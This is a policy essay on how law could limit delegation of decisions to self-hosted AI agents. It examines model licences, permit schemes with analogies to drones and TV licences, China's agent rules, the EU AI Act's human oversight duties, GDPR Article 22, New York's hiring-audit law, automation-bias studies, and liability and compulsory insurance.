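Some developers attach an acceptable-use policy, a list of things that users may not do with the model. Meta's policy for Llama forbids the unlicensed practice of law or medicine. A few licences also restrict delegation. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image model from 2022, bans using the model for fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. If an insurer's model carried a similar term, the insurer would probably break it by letting an agent reject claims unsupervised.

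Most models carry no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found use policies for only 106 (21.2%) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 61.4%. These licences come from open-source software and let anyone use, change and pass on the work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, rejects any that exclude a field of use. A developer who adds a use policy to an Apache-licensed model is therefore trying to take back permission already given. Alibaba does roughly this with Qwen, which made up 19.2% of the sample. It has published a usage policy, but the models' own pages don't mention it.

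Even a well-drafted policy may not bind the person running the model. A contract needs some form of agreement, and Chae and colleagues point out that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Copyright can bind people who never agreed to it, but it protects human authorship, and automated training produces the weights. No court has settled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, someone who got them from a file-sharing site may have no legal obligation to the developer.

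Normally only the developer can enforce the licence, because neither a regulator nor the person whose claim the agent rejected is a party to it. The developer has little to gain from suing a company that adopted its model. Chae and colleagues propose standard use policies and new licences written for models. These would make the terms clearer, and large companies would probably follow them, but developers would still have no way to discover a breach on a private machine.

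### Designing a permit to run agents

A state permit would bind everyone in a country whether or not they had agreed to it, and a public authority would enforce it. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web software project Drupal, compares AI to cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and a bar that serves drunk customers can lose its licence. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. The operator of a self-hosted agent usually decides which tools it can use and which actions need approval, so a rule about supervision would apply to the operator.

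No country seems to require a general permit for running agents, so the details are hypothetical. A legislator would first have to decide who needs one.

The easiest licensing rule to define is one based on hardware, such as a permit for anyone who owns eight or more data-centre chips. But a gaming card can run a 35-billion-parameter model, and a threshold low enough to include gaming cards would require permits from millions of people who only play games.

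A capability trigger would apply to anyone who runs a model above a certain benchmark score. Operators would have to know how their model scores, which is difficult after fine-tuning. As models improved, nearly every operator would need a permit.

A trigger based on scale fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which concerns the total amount of delegation. Suppose the law required a permit for anyone whose agents produce more than 50 million tokens a day. If each agent produces 35 tokens per second, a server with 20 GLM-5.2 agents produces:

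20 × 35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 60 million tokens a day

Five gaming PCs, each running a much weaker model at 150 tokens per second, produce about 65 million tokens a day. Counting decisions or payments would be fairer than counting tokens. Either way, the operator does the counting, and a firm could stay under the licensing threshold by dividing its agents among subsidiaries.

The law could instead require a permit for particular tasks, such as rejecting insurance claims, whatever model or machine does them. This is the closest fit to a limit on delegation, and claimants can see the results and complain. However, legislators have to list the tasks in advance, and an operator can move an agent to a new task by changing a few lines of instructions.

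The permit could belong to the firm, which has assets to lose, or to a named employee, whose career would be at stake. Naming an employee helps only if that person has the authority to stop the agents. The conditions might include keeping logs, having the agents pause for approval before certain decisions, carrying insurance, and letting inspectors in without notice to check that the software still makes the agents pause.

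These conditions apply only to operators who ask for a permit. Governments already have the problem of finding those who don't, because they require permits for several other things that people can do in private.

### Drones, televisions and radios

Anyone can buy a drone and fly it from a garden, but a drone in the air is hard to hide. In the United States, recreational pilots of all but the lightest drones must register once, and commercial operators must register each aircraft. Since March 2024 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, has also enforced Remote ID, a rule that requires drones to broadcast an identifier and their position over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, except in a few designated areas.

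Adoption of Remote ID was slow. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA, reports that in April 2025, a year after enforcement began, only 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones had Remote ID equipment. These are not exact compliance rates, because some drones without the equipment may never have been flown, and the figures exclude people who didn't register. Rupprecht Law, a law firm, counted 4,612 registered drones from four manufacturers that appeared to break the rule, 62% of those manufacturers' total. The firm suspects that many of the operators don't know this.

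After ten years of registration, the FAA still doesn't know how many recreational drones are in use. Its estimates for 2025 range from 0.41 million, based on people with a current registration, to 1.93 million, based on everyone who has ever registered. The number of registrants fell from 392,359 in 2024 to 323,079 in 2025. The FAA thinks the hobby may be shrinking, but it can't tell from the register alone whether people have stopped flying or just stopped registering.

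A signal is also useful only if someone receives it in time. ASSURE puts the range of Remote ID at about ten miles or less and found no national network of receivers. Nearly 90% of the flights it timed lasted less than 35 minutes, so a pilot has often left before an inspector could arrive. About 22% of flights went above 400 feet, the usual legal ceiling. All of these drones were broadcasting their identity, so being identifiable did not deter their pilots very much, though some may have had permission.

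Authorities enforce drone rules better at the few places they guard closely. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a man who faces charges after trying to film a church in Houston. Enforcement elsewhere is still developing. In November 2026 the US government set up a joint process for agencies to evaluate and deploy technology that detects unauthorised drones, according to *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (Newsweek, 2026).

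Watching television is closer to running a local agent, because it happens indoors and neighbours can't see it. A British household needs a licence, which has cost £180 a year since April 2026, to watch live television or the BBC's streaming service. The BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026) estimates that 11.93% of the premises that needed a licence in 2025/26 didn't have one, with a margin of half a percentage point either way. The calculation is:

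evasion rate = 1 − licences in force ÷ (premises × share of premises that need a licence)

For homes, that share was about 87%. It comes mainly from a panel of 7,000 households that let an independent body measure their viewing.

Nearly nine in ten households comply with the TV licence, although nobody can see them watching. One reason is that most homes need a licence, so an address without one is suspicious enough to justify a letter or a visit. Most homes and many firms would not need a permit to run agents, so lacking one would not be suspicious. Cheating also saves a household only £180 a year, whereas an insurer that stops paying people to check claims could save several salaries.

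Even this level of compliance takes a lot of work. McShane's *BBC loses £1.1bn as more households opt out of paying licence fee* reports two million enforcement visits in a year, and the BBC says people have become less willing to answer the door. The National Audit Office's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement 2024-25* puts the income lost to evasion at up to £550 million. Households that don't need a licence have no legal duty to say so, which makes it hard for the BBC to tell an evader from someone who only watches films on Netflix.

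The panel may be the most useful part of the system to copy. A government could pay a representative sample of firms to let it measure their use of agents, then estimate how much delegation happens without a permit. It wouldn't need to catch anyone. The estimate would be too low if the firms with the most to hide refused to take part.

Purchase records are another possible source of evidence. British shops had to report the name and address of everyone who bought a television set, until Parliament ended that duty in 2013. A similar duty for AI servers would be practical, because few companies sell them. Applying it to gaming graphics cards would produce a very long list of people who mostly don't run agents, and it would miss second-hand sales.

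Unlicensed use is easiest to detect in amateur radio. Operators pass an exam and receive a call sign, which American rules require them to transmit at least every ten minutes during a conversation. Anyone with a directional antenna can trace a transmitter, and other amateurs often help because unlicensed users interfere with their conversations. There is no good estimate of how many people transmit illegally. Citizens band radio, a simpler service that became a craze among American drivers in the 1970s, was also traceable, but so many people ignored its permit requirement that the government dropped the requirement in 1983.

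### What a local agent gives off

A self-hosted agent broadcasts no signal. Its server's power use does not stand out, and a gaming PC running an agent may draw no more power than one running a game. Most of the agent's internet traffic is encrypted and looks much like that of other software. An agent that works only on the insurer's own files may produce no outside traffic.

The agent's work reaches outsiders as letters, payments or published programs. The volume may look suspicious for a small firm, and a bank or platform could ask an agent for an identifier that links it to an operator. But the identifier wouldn't show whether a person approved what the agent did. Remote ID for drones has a similar weakness. ASSURE found that the signal alone does not show the purpose of a flight or how the operator is complying with the rules.

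### Adding a condition to an existing permit

Operators who already need a permit for the work itself are much easier to find. In California, for example, a doctor or another qualified health professional has had to make the decision since January 2025 when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. The insurer can use AI to help, but it can't leave the refusal to the AI. This limit on delegation applies equally to closed models and to open-weight models that the insurer runs on its own computers. The state already knows which companies to inspect, because they need its permission to sell health insurance there.

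Since 2017, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has required employees who are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a stock-trading algorithm to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The rule also covers those who supervise that work from day to day. FINRA can fine them or bar them from the securities industry. An insurance regulator could write a similar rule for whoever sets up an AI agent to handle claims. However, the FINRA rule covers only people who work for its member firms, so a private investor who trades her own money with a home-made algorithm doesn't have to register.

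Doctors and lawyers hold licenses in their own names, so they have a personal reason to check an agent's work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers couldn't find the cases. If the citations had been correct, probably nobody would have asked whether the lawyers had checked them. As agents make fewer mistakes, fewer unsupervised agents will be discovered through their errors, and regulators will have to rely more on inspections.

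### China's filing rules

China has no single AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but some of its rules resemble a permit requirement. The 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to file certain public services with regulators, but exempt purely internal use. Reed Smith, a law firm, warns that supplying an AI product to customers or vendors will probably count as offering it to the public. An insurer in Shanghai could therefore use an agent on its own claims without filing, but would probably have to file if it sold the agent to other insurers.

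Later rules have only partly changed this. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy document on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. It sorts agents by their use and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where organisations may use agents, and will impose filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the document relies on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. It also calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone, which could become a limit on delegation.

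Because these tiers depend on what an agent does, a bank or hospital that runs its own agent might have to file once its regulator writes detailed rules. A company's ordinary office agent seems to fall into the lightest tier. The document also proposes exploring platforms where developers would register agents, but it does not require private users to register.

The Chinese state has gone further with its own offices. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, a Chinese guide translated by CSET, covers internal use by central, provincial and local government. It encourages them to use AI for paperwork and urges lower levels to share the systems of higher ones. A government can control its own offices' software through the chain of command, without a permit system.

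So far, the rules with the most visible effect on users have worked through providers. Measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ten days earlier, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were disabling custom agents in their apps. Someone who had built a similar agent on a downloaded copy of Qwen could have kept it. The most recent step is a voluntary convention on developing agents, which 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent issued in November (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). It commits the companies that build agents but not the people who download a model.

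### Operators with a permit to lose

A permit is a strong control over operators who would lose more by forfeiting it than they could save by breaking its conditions. Most insurers, banks, hospitals, brokers and law firms are in this position. For them, adding a condition to an existing permit makes more sense than creating a separate permit for agents, because the regulator already knows who they are, can demand their records and can close the business.

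Many other people need no permit for their work. Only about a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, and anyone may write software, translate documents or design advertisements, all of which agents do well. A freelancer whose agent builds and publishes a program has no permit for the state to withdraw. If a new law required one, she might apply because her clients asked to see it, but an operator who was anonymous or abroad would have little reason to.

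A general permit could put the people who obey it at a disadvantage. Rupprecht Law complains that manufacturers that follow the Remote ID rule have higher costs than competitors that don't. The difference could be much larger with agents, because a permit-holder would pay people to check work that an unlicensed rival sells unchecked.

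## Legal duties on users: the EU AI Act's human oversight rules

Legislators can impose duties on everyone who uses AI in a particular way, whoever made the model and wherever it runs. The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most detailed duties of this kind, and from December 2027 its human oversight rules will apply to some self-hosted agents.

### Who the Act covers

The Act divides most of the relevant duties between deployers and providers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act's definition of "provider" covers more than companies that serve models to users. Anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is its legal provider, even if they built it only for themselves.

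Neither definition depends on who trained the model or who owns the hardware. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The exclusion for personal use depends on the activity. Someone who uses an agent to plan her holiday is not a deployer, but she becomes one if she uses the same agent on the same PC to do paid work for a client.

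Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone sells them or puts them into service for a high-risk use. "Putting into service" includes setting up a system for one's own use, so an office that downloads a free agent and has it screen job applicants can't rely on the exemption.

Most of the Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as marking exams, sorting CVs and scoring people's credit.

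### What the oversight rules require

Article 14 requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to design it so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar means. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and cooperate with the authorities. If the system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is being used.

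Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk uses, the oversight only has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. This is a fairly weak limit on delegation, because a firm could plausibly comply by having one trained employee watch an agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day, as long as the employee can step in.

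The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a package of amendments published on 24 July, postponed them. They will now apply to Annex III uses, including hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the extra burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

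Most systems already in use when the rules begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that sets up a screening agent in November 2027 could perhaps run it for years without taking on the new duties. Replacing its model with a much better one would probably count as a significant change, so the firm would have to choose between keeping the old model and accepting the duties.

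### A recruitment agency with its own agent

Suppose a recruitment agency with twelve employees sets up an agent in 2028. The agent runs an open-weight model on an office workstation, with free scaffolding that one employee adapted. Each night it reads the day's CVs, scores the applicants, puts the top five in a folder and sends rejections to the rest.

This use is clearly high-risk. The European Commission gives almost the same example, a recruitment agency whose tool searches CV databases and produces a shortlist. The agency could not avoid the classification by having a recruiter make the final choice. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a human makes it. If the agent only scheduled interviews or checked professional registrations, it would fall under an exception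 for narrow procedural tasks.

The agency is the deployer, so it owes the Article 26 duties. It is less clear who owes the Act's provider duties, because no supplier sold the agency a hiring system. The model's developer published a general-purpose model and may never have heard of the agency.

Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its legal provider. The agency might count as the provider even without Article 25, since it assembled the system and put it into service for its own use.

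If the scaffolding's maker advertised it as an agent for any kind of office work, the maker might be the legal provider and the agency only the deployer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such a system as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its maker consistently excludes them. The heavier duties would then fall on the maker, who could be a volunteer on another continent. The guidelines are not binding, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing separate guidance on how to divide responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

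If the agency is the legal provider, it must manage the system's risks, check its data, write technical documentation, make sure the system keeps logs, and register it in an EU database. It must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Legal providers of hiring systems do this assessment themselves, so the agency would certify its own agent without outside inspection.

The agency may get little help from the model's developer. Article 25 requires the original provider of a repurposed system to share documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms. The Act also requires a written agreement between the legal provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model inside it. Free and open-source tools are exempt from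 that rule, but general-purpose models are not. Taken literally, the rule might require the agency to have a contract with Alibaba before it could screen CVs with Qwen.

Self-hosting thus gives the agency more legal duties than buying a certified hiring tool would. A customer of such a tool is normally only a deployer, and the vendor writes the documentation and does the assessment. This gives an agency that means to comply a good reason to buy the tool. The extra duties have no effect on an agency that ignores them unless somebody finds out.

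### What evidence would exist, and who would see it

An inspector visiting the agency would need evidence of human oversight beyond a job title on a chart. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what could serve as proof. The agency should be able to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

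Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control, and a self-hosting firm controls all of its logs. If the agency turned logging off anyway, the inspector could prove that records were missing, but might not be able to reconstruct what the agent did without a provider's copy.

Some evidence would reach outsiders. Applicants would have their rejection emails, perhaps hundreds of them sent at three in the morning, and the agency's clients would have the shortlists. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can also demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The agency could lie in its answer, but it would be making a false statement in writing.

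The authority's main difficulty is knowing when to visit an agency. An applicant can complain, but she may know that an AI system screened her only if the agency told her. The Act requires it to, but an agency that breaks the oversight rules could also fail to tell her. As with a permit to run agents, a missing entry in the EU database would not be suspicious. The authority would have to rely on questions from clients, random inspections, and tips from employees, and a firm of twelve has few people who could give a tip.

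The fines may not make up for such a low chance of discovery. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which reproduces the amended penalty rules, puts the maximum for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the higher of the two applies, and for small ones the lower. If the agency has a turnover of €1.5 million, its maximum fine is €45,000. Its expected fine for a year is:

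expected fine = chance of getting caught that year × size of the fine

If the agent saves €30,000 a year in recruiters' time, even the maximum fine would outweigh the saving only if the chance of getting caught were above two in three. The agency also risks an order to stop using the agent, the loss of clients, and lawsuits from applicants. By contrast, a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million for the same breach, and it has many more employees who might report it.

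### How employers responded to New York City's law

Since July 2023, New York City has placed a similar duty on employers that use certain automated hiring tools. They must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from only 13.

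The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and leaves employers to decide whether theirs do. An employer can conclude that its recruiters still have the final say, publish nothing, and look the same as an employer that has no such tool. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell a violation from lawful non-publication.

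The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in about two years. City helpline operators misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

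The EU's rules close one of these gaps. As McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* also points out, keeping a human in the process does not by itself take a hiring tool off the high-risk list. The rules do less about the shortage of complaints. Employers in New York could buy their tools from known vendors, and an inspector might request those vendors' customer lists. An agency that hosts its own tool would be harder to find. The comptroller's result suggests that an authority could still discover much more by examining companies itself than by waiting for candidates to complain.

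### When the task is not on the list

Now suppose the agency has the same agent draft contracts with clients instead. Annex III covers some AI systems that help judges research and apply the law, but it doesn't cover a business writing its own contracts. The high-risk rules would no longer require the agency to have a competent overseer, a stop button or six months of logs. The agency would still have a general duty, which the omnibus made less strict, to support its staff's understanding of AI.

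The high-risk rules also would not apply if the agent set the agency's prices, even if it changed every client's fee overnight without human review. Pricing is high-risk in a few cases, such as life and health insurance for individuals. The European Commission also treats a ride-hailing platform's system as high-risk if it adjusts drivers' pay according to their ratings, because pay is a term of work. In another of its examples, a law firm's system is high-risk because it allocates work among junior lawyers based on their past behaviour. The high-risk rules would generally not cover a system that did those lawyers' drafting for them.

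The pattern follows from the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Kulveit and colleagues worry about how much human work and decision-making moves to AI in total, and most of it could move without any single decision threatening someone's rights. Even an insurer's claims agent is probably outside Annex III in most cases, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's decisions on claims.

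There is no good measure of what share of delegated work the list covers. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In 2023, the German research institute appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in business and found 18% high-risk, 42% not high-risk and 40% unclear. Both figures count systems rather than the amount of work they do, and both predate today's agents. Writing software, one of the main jobs of current agents, is usually outside the list.

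The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of parliament, but only within the areas already on the list and only if they pose a comparable risk of harm. It could not add contract drafting just because agents were replacing the people who used to do it. A general limit on delegation in Europe would therefore need new legislation, although lawmakers could reuse many of the Act's provisions, such as its definition of a deployer.

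### Data protection law and Colorado's replacement law

An older European rule comes closer to an actual limit on delegation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

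Article 22 of the GDPR covers the recruitment agency's automatic rejections and many of an insurer's rejected claims. It applies whichever model the firm uses and whoever owns the server. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than under the AI Act's oversight rules. But Article 22 doesn't cover contract drafting or most price setting, where the agent usually makes no significant decision about an individual. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity.

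Courts have not always accepted that a decision stops being "solely" automated because an employee clicks "approve". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts by automated decision, because the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, the agency's agent might be making the decision when it scores applicants, even if a recruiter sends the emails.

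These cases began with people who knew or suspected that a computer had decided against them. Uber's drivers saw their accounts stop working, and a union helped them sue. Rejected job applicants usually have no such sign that a computer made the decision and no union to help them sue.

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' impact, with lighter duties for some firms with fewer than 50 employees. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mostly requires deployers to give notice, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct data and request human review. Like the EU's rules, it does not depend on where the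 model runs. But Colorado has not yet enforced either version, and both Colorado and the EU have postponed their duties on users after businesses complained about the burden.

### Whether human oversight works

Even a firm that follows the rules may have an overseer who approves whatever the agent recommends. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see oversight as "a panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that the problem gets worse as AI improves, because people trust accurate systems more and then notice fewer of their failures.

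*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) supports this. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI. Those given the better AI assessed applications less accurately than those given the worse one, because they put in less effort and followed its recommendations more readily.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct a biased system. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with simulated AI recommendations that sometimes favoured one race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they had no recommendations or neutral ones, but they followed severely biased recommendations up to about 90% of the time. They were not deciding about real jobs, so a professional with a reputation to protect might be more careful.

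Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to about 46% among very experienced ones.

There is also evidence that people can catch errors. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were more likely to override the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had other information about each family and the authority to disagree with the tool. A recruiter who sees only the five candidates the agent picked cannot tell whether it rejected a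 better one.

So the conditions of the review matter more than the presence of a human. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the agent's, or check a random sample of the applications it rejected. A firm could also add known mistakes to the queue and measure how many its reviewers catch. Dividing working time by the number of approvals can reveal the worst cases. An employee who approves 600 applications in an eight-hour day has an average of 48 seconds for each.

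The Act requires little of this explicitly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises it for making legal providers responsible for awareness of automation bias while giving less attention to the conditions in which deployers' staff work. When one firm is both legal provider and deployer, as the recruitment agency may be, responsibility is no longer split, but there is also no outside company that might design a better review. A vendor could build planted mistakes into its hiring tool and compare results across hundreds of customers, whereas the agency would have to test its own staff and would have only its own results.

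Even a careless reviewer matters to the argument about gradual disempowerment, because the firm still pays a wage. This reduces what it saves by delegating and narrows its advantage over competitors that use more human labour. But the reviewer has almost no influence over what the firm does, so a limit that produced only this kind of oversight would slow delegation while leaving most decisions to the agent.

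## Liability and compulsory insurance for unsupervised agents

A firm can ignore the oversight rules for years if no authority inspects it. But if its agent injures someone, the victim has a reason to investigate and can sue for compensation. The prospect of a lawsuit may persuade a firm to supervise its agents even without inspections, but only if it expects to lose more in court than it saves on supervision.

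### When supervision is worth paying for

Suppose a company manages rented flats and hosts its own agent, which reads tenants' repair requests and decides which are urgent. If the agent treats a smell of gas as a routine repair, there could be an explosion. The company could pay someone to check the agent's decisions. If it cared only about money, it would do so when:

cost of supervision < chance of harm × chance of liability × the smaller of the loss and the company's assets

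The chance of liability is the chance that a court makes the company pay if harm occurs. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a $5 million loss, which supervision would prevent. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. If victims have a 50% chance of winning in court, a rich company expects to pay:

2% × 50% × $5 million = $50,000

A company with only $500,000 cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to pay:

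2% × 50% × $500,000 = $5,000

If supervision costs $60,000 a year, it is worth buying for society as a whole, but the risk of liability would not lead either company to buy it.

The two companies fall short for different reasons. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who escape liability from those who cannot pay, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. The two problems need different remedies. If courts doubled damages to make up for the victims who never win, the rich company would expect to pay $100,000 and would buy supervision, but the small company would still expect to pay $5,000.

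### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay in full "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take up risky activities too readily and then take too little care. Self-hosted agents could make the problem more common, because a person with a $5,000 gaming PC can now take on work that used to require a firm with staff and assets. Lawyers paid a share of the damages rarely sue people with no money, so a lack of assets also reduces the chance of being held liable.

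The size of the problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the operator pays for any harm its agent causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law expects. Suppose that supervision reduces the yearly chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%, and that victims always win when the law is on their side. Under strict liability, supervision saves an operator with less than $5 million the following amount a year:

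(2% − 0.5%) × assets

This covers the $60,000 cost only if the operator has at least $4 million. Under negligence, a careful operator pays nothing, so supervision saves it the full 2% of its assets. An operator with $3 million therefore has enough to cover the cost. Shavell reached the same general conclusion, that negligence gives people with few assets a stronger incentive to take care.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money, such as supervisors' wages. Money spent on care can't go to victims, so care is slightly cheaper for an operator that would go bankrupt anyway. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this effect is small when harm is unlikely.

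Strict liability has two other advantages for limiting delegation. A victim doesn't have to prove that nobody checked the agent, which is hard when the operator holds the only logs. Strict liability also discourages operators from running more agents, because each one adds to the expected damages. Under negligence, an operator that takes proper care can run any number of agents without paying for the harm they still cause.

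### Punitive damages for risks too large to compensate

Some losses would exceed the assets of even the richest company. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could compensate the victims. He proposes that in smaller cases related to a catastrophic risk, courts add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's loss.

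Suppose, as a simplified example, that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but no company could pay for the disaster. If the system also has a 1% chance each year of causing a smaller accident of a related kind, punitive damages of $100 million for that accident would add $1 million a year to the company's expected liability. The company would then have a reason to reduce the larger risk.

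Companies might instead find ways to prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and wants the formula to give most weight to accidents that are hard to prevent without reducing the catastrophic risk. The proposal also fails for disasters that come without smaller accidents first.

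Punitive damages of $100 million would do little to deter a property manager with $500,000, so Weil's plan depends on compulsory insurance for such operators. The proposal he prepared for a talk announced by Harvard College (2026) combined punitive damages with strict liability and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Like pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, that requirement would have little effect on most ordinary delegation.

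### When there is no provider to sue

If the property manager used a closed model, the injured tenants could also try to sue the provider. They might not win, because courts have not settled when a provider is responsible for what its customers' agents do. But a large provider could pay $5 million, and the tenants could use its logs to try to show how the mistake happened.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for harm that another causes. Shavell (2005) finds that it works best if the party that pays can observe how careful the other one is. A provider can partly observe this, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot. Permissive licences also disclaim responsibility for damage. A disclaimer doesn't bind the tenants, who never agreed to it, but they would still have to show that the developer did something wrong, possibly in a court on another continent.

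Self-hosting therefore often leaves victims with only the operator to sue. A large company could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary with few assets to run its agents. Shavell discusses letting victims claim from the parent company, but courts normally allow this only if the parent has abused the legal separation between the two companies. Legislators could make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' agents by default. That would not help against freelancers or anonymous operators, who have no parent company.

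### Europe's new product liability rules

Product liability is another route to compensation, because it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this liability to software. It applies to products that businesses sell or start using after 8 December 2026.

The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a company that assembles an agent from an open-weight model and uses it in its business would probably count. A company that substantially modifies an existing product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service would probably count too. Self-hosting operators can therefore face stricter rules than ordinary customers, as they can under the AI Act.

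The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble in an earlier print, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), putting free software in an open repository does not normally count as supplying it to the market. If a manufacturer builds that software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, rather than the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects.

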